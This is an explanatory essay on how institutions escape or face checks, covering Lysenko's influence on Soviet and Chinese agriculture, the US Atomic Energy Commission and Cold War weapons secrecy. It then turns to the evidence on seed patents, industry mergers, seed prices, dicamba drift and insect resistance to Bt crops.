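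Nobody has a reliable figure for how much grain the Soviet Union lost because of Lysenko. Some breeders limited the damage by praising his methods while using genetics, as Vavilov's student Pavel Lukyanenko did to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. The biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin argued in 1976 that Soviet wheat yields rose fastest during Lysenko's dominance, though they might have risen faster without him. Historians are more confident that he delayed hybrid maize and badly damaged Soviet biology for a generation.

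In China, planners adopted Lysenko's theory that plants of the same species don't compete, and during the Great Leap Forward they made peasants sow crops far too densely. But the economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang (2005) attributed 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to two other policies, moving resources from farming into industry and taking too much grain from peasants. One-party rule did not make Lysenko's success inevitable, since biologists in communist East Germany mostly ignored him.

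### The Atomic Energy Commission

A public body in a democracy can also escape effective checks. In 1946 the US Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission control of nearly all American nuclear technology. In 1954 it told the commission to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Secrecy kept outsiders from checking much of the commission's work, and the congressional committee that supervised it was enthusiastic about nuclear power.

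From 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission tested bombs above ground in Nevada and assured people living downwind that they were safe. It warned makers of photographic film before tests, because fallout fogged their film, but it did not warn families about radioactive iodine in milk. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that the iodine would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,000 to 212,000. The commission also withheld until 1973 a study from the mid-1960s that estimated severe damage from a large reactor accident.

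But the Atomic Energy Commission could not silence its critics as Lysenko had. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists it funded, lost staff and money after attacking its radiation limits, but they continued to publish and testify. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had neglected environmental law, and the next year its own experts questioned emergency cooling systems at public hearings. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and assigned the promotion and regulation of nuclear power to separate agencies.

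That correction took two decades and did not end accidents. The most serious accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened under the new regulator. The case is therefore better evidence that a promoter conceals risks than that it causes more accidents.

### Rivals at home and abroad

Courts, newspapers and opposition parties are internal rivals that can expose or remove a government. Foreign states are external rivals. They usually can't remove a government, but they can threaten it, and the government may take dangerous risks to keep up with them.

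The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one first. An American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout contaminated islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By the mid-1980s the two countries together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

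Internal rivalry did not always restrain this race. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. Soviet managers faced the same foreign pressure without public scrutiny. After a tank of waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in 1957, the government moved about 10,000 people from their homes but did not admit the accident for three decades.

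The secret Soviet biological weapons programme also combined foreign pressure with domestic secrecy. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how Soviet leaders, doubting that the Americans had stopped, greatly expanded their own work. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biologist influential in the party, had argued that military money would help Soviet biology catch up after Lysenko. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

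The Soviet Union was therefore competing with a country that had already given up its biological weapons. The United States faced the same rivalry, but it gave them up after the press and Congress had begun to scrutinise its chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon also had other reasons. The country already had nuclear weapons, and scientists had warned that poorer states could cheaply copy any biological weapon it developed.

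A foreign rival can also force a government to accept the facts. Soviet ideologists planned to condemn quantum physics and relativity as they had condemned genetics, but Borinskaya and colleagues report that the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Relying on a false theory of physics could have left Stalin without a working bomb. The Cold War had the opposite effect on genetics, because it helped Lysenko by making scientists with Western contacts look disloyal.

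### Poverty, war and ideology

Governments without internal rivals differ from democracies in other ways that affect how many people die. They often govern poorer countries, and Plümper and Neumayer found that richer countries suffer fewer famine deaths. They are also often at war. The World Peace Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* lists armed conflict as the immediate trigger for 36 of 68 famines since 1870, and climate and other natural causes for 16.

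Statisticians can compare countries with similar incomes and levels of conflict, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because dictators start some wars and come to power through others. Researchers who ignore war will blame dictatorship for some deaths that war would have caused anyway, while those who compare only countries with similar levels of conflict will leave out the deaths that dictators cause by starting wars.

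Ideology is even harder to separate from power. Rummel attributes 138 million deaths to totalitarian rule, 110 million of them to communist governments, and a few of those governments caused most of the 110 million. Communist leaders sought absolute power because of what they believed, so the two causes nearly always appear together. The Indian states of Kerala and West Bengal are a partial exception. Communist parties won elections there and governed for long periods without killing on a remotely similar scale. This suggests the ideology is much less deadly when voters can remove those who hold it. But these parties also had no army of their own, and the national government could dismiss them.

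## The case of seeds: patents, mergers and prices

Seed companies have had far less power than a one-party state, but farmers and campaigners have complained for decades about how a few of them use it. Researchers can check much of this complaint against government records of seed prices, patents and mergers.

### How seed became property

A farmer who grows a crop usually grows more seed as well, so it is hard to sell seed to the same farmer twice. For this reason, American companies did little breeding before 1970. According to *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness*, a 2023 study by MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), public institutions bred most new varieties, while companies multiplied and distributed the seed. Farmers replanted part of their harvest, and some cleaned the surplus and sold it to neighbours.

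Corn (maize) was the main exception. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred parent lines, and seed saved from the crop yields less than the original, so farmers buy new seed every year. The seed company keeps the parent lines secret and needs no special law to stop people copying its product.

Congress gave breeders of other crops some protection in the Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970. A breeder can obtain a certificate for a new variety, and anyone else then needs permission to sell its seed. The Act exempts farmers who replant seed they have saved from a protected variety, and rival breeders who use the variety to breed new ones. At first farmers could also sell some saved seed to each other, but Congress ended that in 1994. After the Act, private varieties gradually replaced public ones in soybeans but not in wheat.

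The courts then allowed stronger protection for living things through utility patents. A utility patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, and it has neither of the Act's exemptions. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, could patent a bacterium he had engineered to break down oil. Five years later, the Patent Office's appeal board applied the same reasoning to plants.

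An Iowa seed dealer, J.E.M. Ag Supply, challenged plant patents after Pioneer Hi-Bred sued it for reselling patented corn seed. J.E.M. argued that Congress meant its special laws for plants to be the only protection. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to two in *J.E.M. v. Pioneer* (2001). A breeder may therefore take out a certificate, a patent or both.

| Action | Under a certificate | Under a utility patent |
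|---|---|---|
| A farmer replants saved seed | Allowed | Needs the owner's permission |
| A farmer sells saved seed for planting | Needs the owner's permission | Needs the owner's permission |
| A rival breeds new varieties from it | Allowed | Needs the owner's permission |

MacDonald and colleagues compared variety names and found that about a third of new soybean varieties from 2001 to 2021 had both kinds of protection. Farmers and rival breeders cannot use the 1970 exemptions for those varieties until the patent expires. Only the United States, Australia, Japan and South Korea grant patents on new crop varieties, although Canada and members of the European Union patent engineered traits.

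### One trait from the laboratory to the field

A trait is a property that breeders have bred or engineered into a crop. The best-known engineered trait is the Roundup Ready soybean's tolerance of glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. Monsanto began selling the soybean in 1996. Glyphosate kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need. Monsanto's scientists found a bacterium with a version of the enzyme that works despite glyphosate, and they put the gene for that version into soybeans. A farmer could then spray a whole field and kill only the weeds.

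Monsanto patented the invention, put the trait into its own varieties and licensed it to other seed companies for theirs. Many of Monsanto's competitors were therefore also paying it. By 2009, crops with traits that Monsanto owned or licensed grew on 95 per cent of American soybean acres, 81 per cent of corn acres and 79 per cent of cotton acres. Its share of soybean seed sales was only about 28 per cent, so measuring concentration by seed brand would have badly underestimated how much depended on one company.

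Farmers who bought the seed signed a contract that let them plant it for one season and sell the crop for food, feed or processing. They could not save seed from the crop, supply it to anyone else for planting, or use it for breeding or research.

Vernon Bowman, a farmer in Indiana, thought he had found a way round this. He bought Roundup Ready seed for his main crop each year and did not replant it. For a riskier late-season crop, he bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator, which sells them mainly for food and feed. For eight seasons he planted these, sprayed the crop with glyphosate and saved seed from the survivors. Monsanto sued, and a court ordered him to pay about $84,000.

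Bowman relied on the rule that a patent holder loses control of an item once it has sold it. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled against him. He could eat the beans, resell them or feed them to animals, but the sale did not entitle him to make new ones by planting them. The justices reasoned that if it did, Monsanto's patent would be worth little after the first sale. Bowman had no contract with Monsanto for the elevator beans, so the patent alone was enough to stop him from replanting.

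Licences also restrained larger rivals. In 2009 Monsanto sued DuPont, which owned Pioneer, for combining the Roundup Ready trait with DuPont's own competing trait in the same seed. DuPont replied that Monsanto was using its licences to suppress competition. A jury awarded Monsanto $1 billion in 2012. The next year the companies dropped their claims against each other, and DuPont agreed to pay at least $1.75 billion for access to Monsanto's newer traits. The Justice Department had meanwhile investigated Monsanto's conduct in the seed market and closed the case without acting.

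The patent on the first Roundup Ready soybean expired in time for the 2015 season, and the University of Arkansas released a variety with the trait that farmers could save and replant. Such releases have been rare. A seller must maintain regulatory approvals in every country where farmers grow the crop, and often in countries that import it. The patent holder or a licensee usually pays for these approvals and may have little reason to keep paying once it has a newer, patented trait to sell. MacDonald and colleagues thought it unclear whether generic versions of most early traits would ever reach the market.

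### Who may test the seed

The ban on research also affected scientists. In February 2009, 26 public-sector specialists in corn insects complained to the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates crops engineered to make their own insecticide. They wrote that under the companies' agreements "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". Scientists could buy ordinary seed or pesticides and test them freely, but they needed the company's permission to test engineered seed. Companies sometimes refused or insisted on seeing the results before publication. Most of the 26 withheld their names because they feared losing the companies' cooperation.

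Farmers get much of what they know about seed from university scientists, so a company that controls those scientists' access to its seed also controls part of what its customers can find out. This is a different kind of harm from a high price, because a seller has less reason to make its product safe when buyers can't judge the risk.

The companies soon gave way on much of this. Their trade body, the American Seed Trade Association, published principles for research later in 2009, and companies signed broad agreements with universities. Scientists could then study seed already on sale, including its yield and its effects on insects, and publish without asking permission for each project. The principles were voluntary, and they did not cover seed not yet on sale, or breeding from the seed and analysing its genes. Congress has never given scientists a general right to experiment on patented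 seed.

Some breeders still object. USDA's *More and Better Choices for Farmers* (2023) draws on comments from farmers, breeders and seed companies. Several commenters described licences that override the research and breeding exemptions of the 1970 Act. Others said that a small breeding programme threatened with a lawsuit may abandon a line of work even if it expects to win. USDA did not try to verify each comment, so the comments are better evidence of what breeders worry about than of how often companies go to court.

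### From six companies to four

A company that owned a valuable trait also needed good varieties to put it in and dealers to sell them. From the late 1990s, these companies therefore bought seed companies. Monsanto's share of American corn seed sales rose from 11 per cent in 2000–03 to 34 per cent in 2008–11, while the share of companies outside the main five fell from 41 to 17 per cent.

By 2015 six companies dominated the world market for seeds and farm chemicals: BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta. ChemChina, a Chinese state company, bought Syngenta in 2017 for $43 billion. Dow and DuPont merged the same year and later spun off their joint agricultural business as Corteva. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, after offering $66 billion. The buyers said they needed to be larger to pay for research, and that one company selling both seeds and chemicals would design better combinations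 of the two. Opponents expected higher prices and less research.

Regulators allowed all three deals but made the companies sell some businesses to preserve competition. Bayer's sale was the largest. Bayer and Monsanto had about 20 and 34 per cent of the American cotton seed market, so combining their shares would have raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by about 1,340 points. Bayer sold its American cotton seed business to BASF, along with its soybean, canola and vegetable seed businesses. BASF also bought the LibertyLink trait, which makes crops tolerate a different weedkiller and had helped Bayer win soybean sales from Monsanto.

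The US Justice Department was less strict about corn seed. Dow had only 4 per cent of sales, but DuPont had 35 per cent, so their merger added about 285 points to the index of market concentration, bringing it above 2,600. Under the guidelines then in force, a rise of more than 200 points to a level above 2,500 created a presumption that a merger would increase market power. National shares are only a rough guide, because farmers need varieties suited to their region. The department's complaint about Dow and DuPont's farm products nevertheless covered only weedkillers and insecticides, whereas Brazil made Dow sell a corn seed business.

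USDA usually reports that, after the mergers, Bayer and Corteva together had 72 per cent of corn and 66 per cent of soybeans in 2018–20. The department describes these as shares of planted acres, but they are estimates of shares of seed sales. MacDonald and colleagues calculated them by adding the merging companies' shares from 2016–17, so the figures cannot show whether the merged companies later gained or lost customers.

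New companies can still compete in breeding and selling seed, as Americot has in cotton. The Texas company, which sells varieties with licensed traits, went from less than 1 per cent of cotton acres in 2004–07 to 27 per cent in 2018–20, second only to Bayer's 38 per cent. But an entrant that licenses its traits still depends on the companies that own them.

In 2021 the four groups that emerged from the mergers had agricultural sales of $22.6 billion (Bayer), $16.7 billion (Syngenta Group), $15.7 billion (Corteva) and $9.7 billion (BASF). In October 2025 Corteva announced that it would split into a seed company and a pesticide company in the second half of 2026. The split would undo the combination of seeds and pesticides that Dow and DuPont had presented as a benefit of merging, but it would not increase the number of companies selling seed. BASF has also been preparing to sell shares in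 its agricultural business.

The large companies also sue each other and settle. Corteva sued Bayer in 2022 over patents on corn that tolerates Roundup, and the two ended the case in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corteva, Bayer End Suit Over Roundup-Resistant Corn Patents* (2026).

Some of the clearest allegations of exclusion concern chemicals whose patents had already expired. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission and ten states accused Corteva and Syngenta of paying distributors loyalty rebates to keep out cheaper generic pesticides. Corteva settled the case for $35 million in September 2026 (Konnath's *Corteva Will Pay $35M To Resolve FTC Pesticide Rebate Case*, 2026). The company had already agreed to pay farmers $85 million over similar allegations (DTN Progressive Farmer's *Corteva to Pay $85M in Settlement*, 2026).

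Farmers did worse when they alleged a conspiracy. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit accusing the big four and others of colluding to keep chemical prices high. The judges found that the farmers had not alleged facts suggesting an agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Syngenta, Corteva Freed From Farmer Crop-Input Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). Companies in a concentrated market can all charge high prices without agreeing to do so, and antitrust law does not forbid that.

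### Corteva v. Inari

A lawsuit between Corteva and a much smaller company, Inari, tested what a newcomer may do with patented seed. To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for others to make it. A written description often isn't enough for a plant, so seed companies deposit samples with a body such as the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a nonprofit store of biological material. The public can request the samples once the Patent Office grants the patent.

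Inari obtained Corteva's seeds from the ATCC more than 200 times. Corteva sued in September 2023, alleging that Inari had then shipped the seeds abroad, slightly edited their engineered traits and applied for American patents on the edited versions. In *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026), Inari maintained that it had bought the samples lawfully from a public system, that Corteva had bought thousands of competitors' samples there too, and that it had sold no product containing the disputed inventions. Inari also asked the court to declare five Corteva patents and more than 230 certificates invalid.

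On 11 May 2026, the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), without taking a position on who should win. They argued that ordering a deposited seed and sequencing its genes is like reading the text of an ordinary patent, and so cannot infringe the patent. They were concerned that new competitors would be kept out of the market, because a newcomer that couldn't study the existing seed could neither improve on it nor know which patents to avoid. The USDA estimated that Bayer and Corteva controlled 85 per cent of the intellectual property in corn and 76 per cent in soybeans. The lawyers accepted that other uses could infringe, such as growing the seed commercially in the United States during the life of the patent.

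The judge, John Murphy, agreed with the principle but not with Inari's use of it. *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc* (Murphy, 2026), the first of several rulings that August, threw out Inari's claims that Corteva had engaged in false advertising and abused the legal process. Eleven days later Murphy wrote that everyone accepted the public's right to "read" a deposit, and that Corteva was complaining about something else. He described Inari's conduct as a "deliberate and thoughtful plan" to exploit Corteva's technology while hoping to evade its American rights. He left a jury to decide whether Inari had broken the ATCC's contracts, which forbade commercial use of the seed and its transfer to others.

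Corteva and Inari settled three days into the trial, before the jury could decide the case, according to Law360's *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial*. Martin (2026), in *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement*, reports that Inari agreed to destroy the seed it had obtained from Corteva's deposits and related material it had developed from them. Inari will also transfer intellectual property in its edited versions of Corteva's traits, and the two companies plan to negotiate licences. The other terms are confidential.

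A new company therefore still doesn't know how far it can study a deposited seed before that counts as using it. This uncertainty favours established companies, which can better afford a three-year lawsuit. But the case is weak evidence that patents prevent original work, since Inari had started from Corteva's own traits. It is better evidence of the breeding exemption's value, because any rival could have bred new varieties from Corteva's seed if Corteva had held only certificates.

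### What farmers pay

Between 1990 and 2020, the price of seed for corn, soybeans and cotton, crops that are now mostly genetically engineered, rose by an average of 463 per cent, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose by 56 per cent. American consumer prices roughly doubled, so after inflation this seed cost nearly three times as much in 2020 as in 1990.

USDA's publications give different figures for the overall rise in seed prices. MacDonald and colleagues put it at 270 per cent, as does Fuglie (2023) in *Prices for genetically modified seeds have risen much faster than non-GM seeds*. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023) gives 270 per cent in its text but 170 per cent in its highlights. The gap of exactly 100 points suggests that somebody confused a rise *to* 270, from a base of 100,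 with a rise *of* 270 per cent. On either figure, seed prices rose at least three times as much as crop prices.

The publications also disagree about when seed prices peaked for the mostly engineered crops. Fuglie and MacDonald put the peak in 2012, at 600 per cent above the 1990 level, and Fuglie puts it in 2014, at 639 per cent. By 2020 prices had fallen by between a fifth and a quarter. The largest mergers took place during that fall, so they did not cause the earlier rise, though they might have kept prices from falling further. Crop prices had dropped too, and seed companies find it harder to charge high prices when farmers have less money.

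Seed also changed between 1990 and 2020. A bag in 2020 might contain several traits, some of which replaced insecticide, ploughing or labour that the farmer used to pay for separately. The index includes the extra cost of the seed but not these savings.

Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry (2019), cited by MacDonald and colleagues, estimated that engineered traits in corn and soybeans added more than $5 billion a year to the American economy. Farmers kept 44 per cent of this, and seed companies got 56 per cent. Farmers were therefore better off than they would have been without engineered seed, but the estimate does not show how they would have done if several companies had competed to sell equally good traits.

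In 2018, economists at the OECD looked directly for effects of concentration, in what MacDonald and colleagues call the most comprehensive analysis of the question. The OECD study covered several crops in the United States and European countries and found no significant correlation between concentration and the price of field-crop seed. In European field crops, it also found no significant relationship between concentration and how quickly companies introduced new varieties.

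These results count against the view that concentration alone explains high seed prices, but they do not rule out an effect. A moderate effect is easy to miss with a limited number of crops and countries. Companies with better seed also tend to win larger market shares and charge more, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The European test of innovation left out genetically engineered crops, where the worry about concentration is greatest. The OECD published the study in the year that Bayer bought Monsanto, too early to observe the mergers' effects.

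Large investment funds hold shares in several seed companies at once, which may give managers less reason to undercut competitors that their main shareholders also own. Mohammad Torshizi and Jennifer Clapp (2021) examined American prices from 1997 to 2017 and linked the growth of this common ownership to higher prices for corn, soybean and cotton seed. But the use of patented traits grew in the same years, so it is hard to be sure how much of the price increase common ownership caused.

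### The companies' defence

Seed companies answer that high prices pay for seed that would not otherwise exist. Corteva said in a 2023 news release that it spends nearly $4 million a day on research and that a new engineered trait takes almost 16 years to reach farmers. Seed is also unusually easy to copy, because planting it produces more seed. Without a patent, a company might work on a trait for 16 years and sell it for only one season before its customers began selling seed they had grown from it.

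The companies can add that nobody forced farmers to buy engineered seed. Conventional seed remained available, yet engineered varieties of corn, soybeans and cotton became dominant within a few years of their launch. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that farmers who adopted engineered crops increased their profits by an average of 68 per cent, even after paying more for seed. The gains were larger in developing countries than in rich ones.

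Research spending also grew. The seven largest seed companies, including the firms they later absorbed, spent less than $2 billion on crop research in 1990 and more than $7 billion in 2014. A new corn hybrid stayed on the market for four or five years in 1997 but for less than three by 2009, a change that economists who measured it attributed to faster innovation. Seed prices had also risen sharply in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers rushed to buy hybrid corn even though it cost far more than ordinary seed. Many more companies sold seed then, so prices can rise sharply even when the industry has far more than four firms.

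All this is a good argument for letting companies charge for their inventions, but a less convincing defence of the mergers. The companies spent about 10 per cent of their agricultural revenue on research throughout, so research spending rose with sales, and there is no sign that larger companies spent a greater share of their income on research. This spending fell after 2014, before the mergers, and had only partly recovered by 2021. Contrary to the companies' argument, Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo and David Schimmelpfennig reported in a 2004 USDA study that companies did less research relative to their sales as the seed industry consolidated in the late 1990s.

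### Better seed, patents or lost rivalry

Nobody has measured precisely how much each cause contributed to the price rise, but the evidence allows a rough ranking. Farmers were willing to pay so much more because the seed was better. They kept buying at the higher price, and Ciliberto and his co-authors estimate that farmers still kept more than $2 billion a year of the benefit.

Patents let the companies collect the rest. If other seed companies had been free to copy the traits, competition would have pushed the premium down towards the small extra cost of producing seed that contained them. Farmers would then have kept nearly all of the gain from the traits that existed, but there would probably have been fewer traits, because the premium paid for some of their development.

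The loss of rivalry probably raised prices too, but by less than either of these. The OECD found no clear effect, the common-ownership study found one that is hard to isolate, and prices fell during the years of the largest mergers. Monsanto had a near-monopoly of soybean traits mainly because it invented and patented the leading one, so blocking every later merger would not have removed it. Mergers matter most when they put competing patented traits under one owner, so the sale of LibertyLink to BASF may have protected farmers more than any change in the number of seed brands.

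A government that wanted more competition could therefore change the patent rules and leave the companies as they are. USDA has proposed considering an exemption to utility patents for research or breeding, like the one Congress wrote into the 1970 Act. Rivals could then breed from the best existing varieties without waiting up to twenty years. The original breeder would lose some sales to them and so have less reason to invest. Wheat is a reason for caution, because private breeders largely stayed away from it when certificates were the only protection available.

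## Field evidence on the hazards of genetically modified crops

High seed prices hurt the farmers who buy the seed, but crops can also harm people who never bought it. This section uses five well-documented episodes to ask whether such harm came from too few companies, rivalry between companies or wide use. One of them, the corn blight of 1970, came before genetic engineering, but it is the best test of whether competing breeders produce diverse crops.

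People remember these episodes because something went wrong. They can show how a harm came about, but not how often engineered crops cause harm or whether industries with more companies have fewer accidents. Answering those questions would require comparing them with similar crops and markets where nothing went wrong.

### Dicamba drift

Years of spraying glyphosate on Roundup Ready crops left American farmers with weeds that glyphosate no longer killed. Monsanto then engineered cotton and soybeans to tolerate dicamba, a weedkiller from the 1960s that imitates a plant hormone and causes fatal, uncontrolled growth. This let farmers spray dicamba over the growing crop in summer. Until then they had mostly sprayed it before planting, because it tends to drift away from where it is sprayed.

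Wind can carry dicamba droplets away during spraying. Dicamba can also evaporate from leaves or soil hours or days later, especially in hot weather, and travel a mile or more. A farmer can avoid droplet drift by waiting for a calm day, but vapour drift depends on the weather after spraying. Ordinary soybeans, fruit trees, vegetables and oaks are all sensitive to small doses. Low doses can also change how plants flower. According to KBIA's *An herbicide had a strange effect on this weed* (2026), ecologists at the University of Michigan found that wood sorrel, a common weed, produced more but smaller flowers after low doses, and they don't yet know how this affects pollinating insects.

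Monsanto began selling dicamba-tolerant cotton seed in 2015 and soybean seed in 2016, before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved a less volatile form of dicamba for use on them. Some farmers illegally sprayed the old form. For the 2017 season the EPA approved new versions from Monsanto, DuPont and BASF, with label restrictions that it expected to "eliminate any offsite exposures". University weed scientists estimated that drift damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans that year, some 4 per cent of the national crop. The estimate appears in *Nat'l Family Farm Coalition v. USEPA*, a 2020 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit.

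In October 2015, Monsanto projected 2,765 complaints for 2017, according to a company document that emerged in a later trial and was reported by Investigate Midwest (2020). State agriculture departments investigated 2,708 that year. The two figures may not count the same things, and both understate the damage, since an Indiana official estimated that only one in ten affected farmers filed a complaint.

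Drift also helped sell the seed. Suppose tolerant seed costs an extra $10 an acre and its better weed control is worth only $6 an acre to a farmer, so he won't buy it. If drift from his neighbours' spraying would cost him $8 an acre on ordinary soybeans, he will buy it, although he would be better off if nobody used it. He may then start spraying too, which gives other neighbours the same reason to switch.

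Owners of seed companies told the EPA that their customers were buying dicamba-tolerant soybeans to protect their crops from the herbicide. The trait spread from a quarter of American soybeans in 2017 to about half in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit judges saw a substantial risk of a monopoly or near-monopoly. An EPA memorandum by Tindall, Becker and colleagues (2021), *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba*, reported that farmers sprayed dicamba on about half of the tolerant crop in 2020. Some of the farmers who didn't spray probably wanted protection, while others preferred the varieties' yields.

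Bader Farms, which ran Missouri's largest peach orchard, sued Monsanto and BASF over its dying trees. Evidence at the trial showed that Monsanto had marketed its seed as "protection from your neighbor" and that BASF had listed "defensive planting" as a market opportunity. Monsanto had also refused academics' requests to test how readily its new dicamba vaporised. In 2020 a jury awarded $15 million in compensation and $250 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $60 million.

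Two years later the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the $15 million. It ordered a new trial on the punitive damages because the jury should have assessed each company separately, and in April 2024 it confirmed that BASF must face that trial (Bloomberg Law's *BASF Peach Orchard Pesticides Case Requires New Damages Trial* (2024)). More than 100 other growers had brought similar suits, and Bayer, which by then owned Monsanto, offered up to $400 million to settle them, according to Insurance Journal's *Bayer, BASF Win New Trial on $60 Million Damage Award* (2022).

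Bader could not tell whose dicamba had hit his trees. He won anyway, because Monsanto was the only company selling dicamba-tolerant seed, and without that seed his neighbours would have had no reason to spray in summer. The judges' opinion in *Bader Farms, Inc. v. BASF Corporation* (Justia, 2022) contrasted this with a case against 13 makers of a drug for preventing miscarriage, which the plaintiffs lost because they could not show whose product their mothers had taken. Bader might have lost for the same reason if several companies had sold tolerant seed, so in this case the monopoly made Monsanto easier to hold to account.

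Wide use of dicamba, a volatile weedkiller sold by competing companies, caused the drift. Monsanto's control of the dicamba-tolerance trait let it profit from its customers' fear of drift, which may have weakened its interest in preventing it, but more sellers of tolerant seed would not have stopped the vapour from spreading. The main rival system uses a different weedkiller, 2,4-D, and its soybeans have no protection against dicamba. In Illinois, Kevin Johnson's family agrees with its neighbours on which tolerant soybeans to plant, so that none of their fields is vulnerable to another's spray (KSMU's *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026)).

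Rules that applied to every farmer in a state seem to have worked better than the federal label. The Ninth Circuit judges compared complaints in states that added their own limits in 2018 with complaints in Illinois, which added none.

| State | Extra limit in 2018 | Complaints in 2017 | Complaints in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No spraying after 20 June or above 85°F | 250 | 29 |
| Arkansas | No spraying from 16 April to 31 October | 986 | 200 |
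| Illinois | None | 245 | 330 |

Some of the fall may have occurred because farmers gave up complaining or switched to tolerant seed, but Illinois farmers could do both too. The federal label, by contrast, grew to forty pages and became nearly impossible to obey. Two Purdue University specialists calculated that the weather near one Indiana research station allowed only 47 hours of legal spraying in June 2018.

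The Ninth Circuit cancelled the approvals in June 2020. The EPA issued new ones that October with tighter restrictions, yet in 2021 it received about 3,500 reports of damage, covering more than a million acres of soybeans. EPA officials saw little change from earlier years. A federal court in Arizona cancelled the new approvals in February 2024. In its order, *CBD v. EPA* (2024), the court cited the earlier finding that drift coerced farmers into buying tolerant seed.

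Farmers were still allowed to use up existing stocks in the summer of 2024, but they could not spray dicamba over their crops in 2025. The EPA approved three dicamba products on 6 February 2026. The approval lasts until 6 February 2028, and the environmental groups that won the earlier cases have challenged it in the Ninth Circuit, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. The new label cuts the number of sprayings allowed each year from four to two and forbids spraying when the forecast reaches 95°F. But it drops the federal ban on spraying after June, even though Minnesota's complaints had fallen sharply under a similar cut-off date.

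### Insects that survive Bt crops

Bt crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and so produce a protein that kills certain insects. Farmers can spray less insecticide, but the protein is present all season, so any insect that can survive it has a large advantage.

A refuge, an area planted with the same crop without the Bt protein, slows the spread of resistance. Suppose an insect can survive on the Bt crop only if it inherits a rare gene variant from both parents, and one in a thousand copies of the gene is that variant. About one insect in a million will then survive. Without a refuge, the survivors can mate only with each other, so all their offspring will be resistant. With a refuge, ordinary insects vastly outnumber the survivors, so each survivor will almost certainly mate with an ordinary insect. Their offspring inherit a single copy of the variant and die on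 the Bt crop.

Refuges work less well against the corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat the plant's roots. The dose of toxin in Bt corn is too low to reliably kill rootworms with partial resistance, so farmers need larger refuges. In 2002 most of the EPA's scientific advisers recommended planting half of each farm's corn as a refuge, but the agency required 20 per cent.

Growers gain by planting even less refuge. Suppose 100 farms share one population of insects. A refuge costs the farm that plants it $1,000 in lost crops and, by delaying resistance, saves the 100 farms a total of $3,000, of which that farm gets only $30. If every farm plants one, each ends up $2,000 better off, but any one of them could gain another $970 by not planting its own. Insects fly between fields whichever company sold the seed, so adding seed companies doesn't change this calculation.

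The EPA made the companies responsible for making sure their customers planted refuges. In 2009 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, used industry figures to show that about a quarter of Bt corn growers had broken at least one refuge rule the year before. That same year Aaron Gassmann, an entomologist at Iowa State University, collected rootworms from Iowa fields where Bt corn was suffering heavy damage. The rootworms were resistant to Monsanto's protein, and farmers had planted corn containing it in those fields for at least three years in a row. Gassmann and his colleagues later found that such insects also resisted a similar protein from Syngenta, so a rival company's product could already have lost much of its effect by the time farmers switched to it.

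Tabashnik and Carriere (2025), in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, count at least 31 cases in which insects have evolved enough resistance to reduce a Bt crop's benefits. They also find that Bt resistance in rootworms is associated with greater damage to newer corn that combines Bt proteins with a second way of killing the insects.

A 2025 study in *Science* used 12 years of field trials and seed records from ten Midwestern states (Iowa State University). It estimated that planting too much rootworm-resistant corn cost $1.6 billion (Beckwith, *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*). David Hennessy, one of its authors, said that individual growers ignore the harm they do to others by making rootworms more resistant. But that doesn't explain why many growers, especially in the eastern Corn Belt, also planted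 more than was profitable for themselves (Purdue University, *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits*, 2025). They may have misjudged the threat from rootworms, or struggled to find good seed without the trait. If seed was the problem, market concentration may be partly responsible, because a few companies decide which traits are bundled together.

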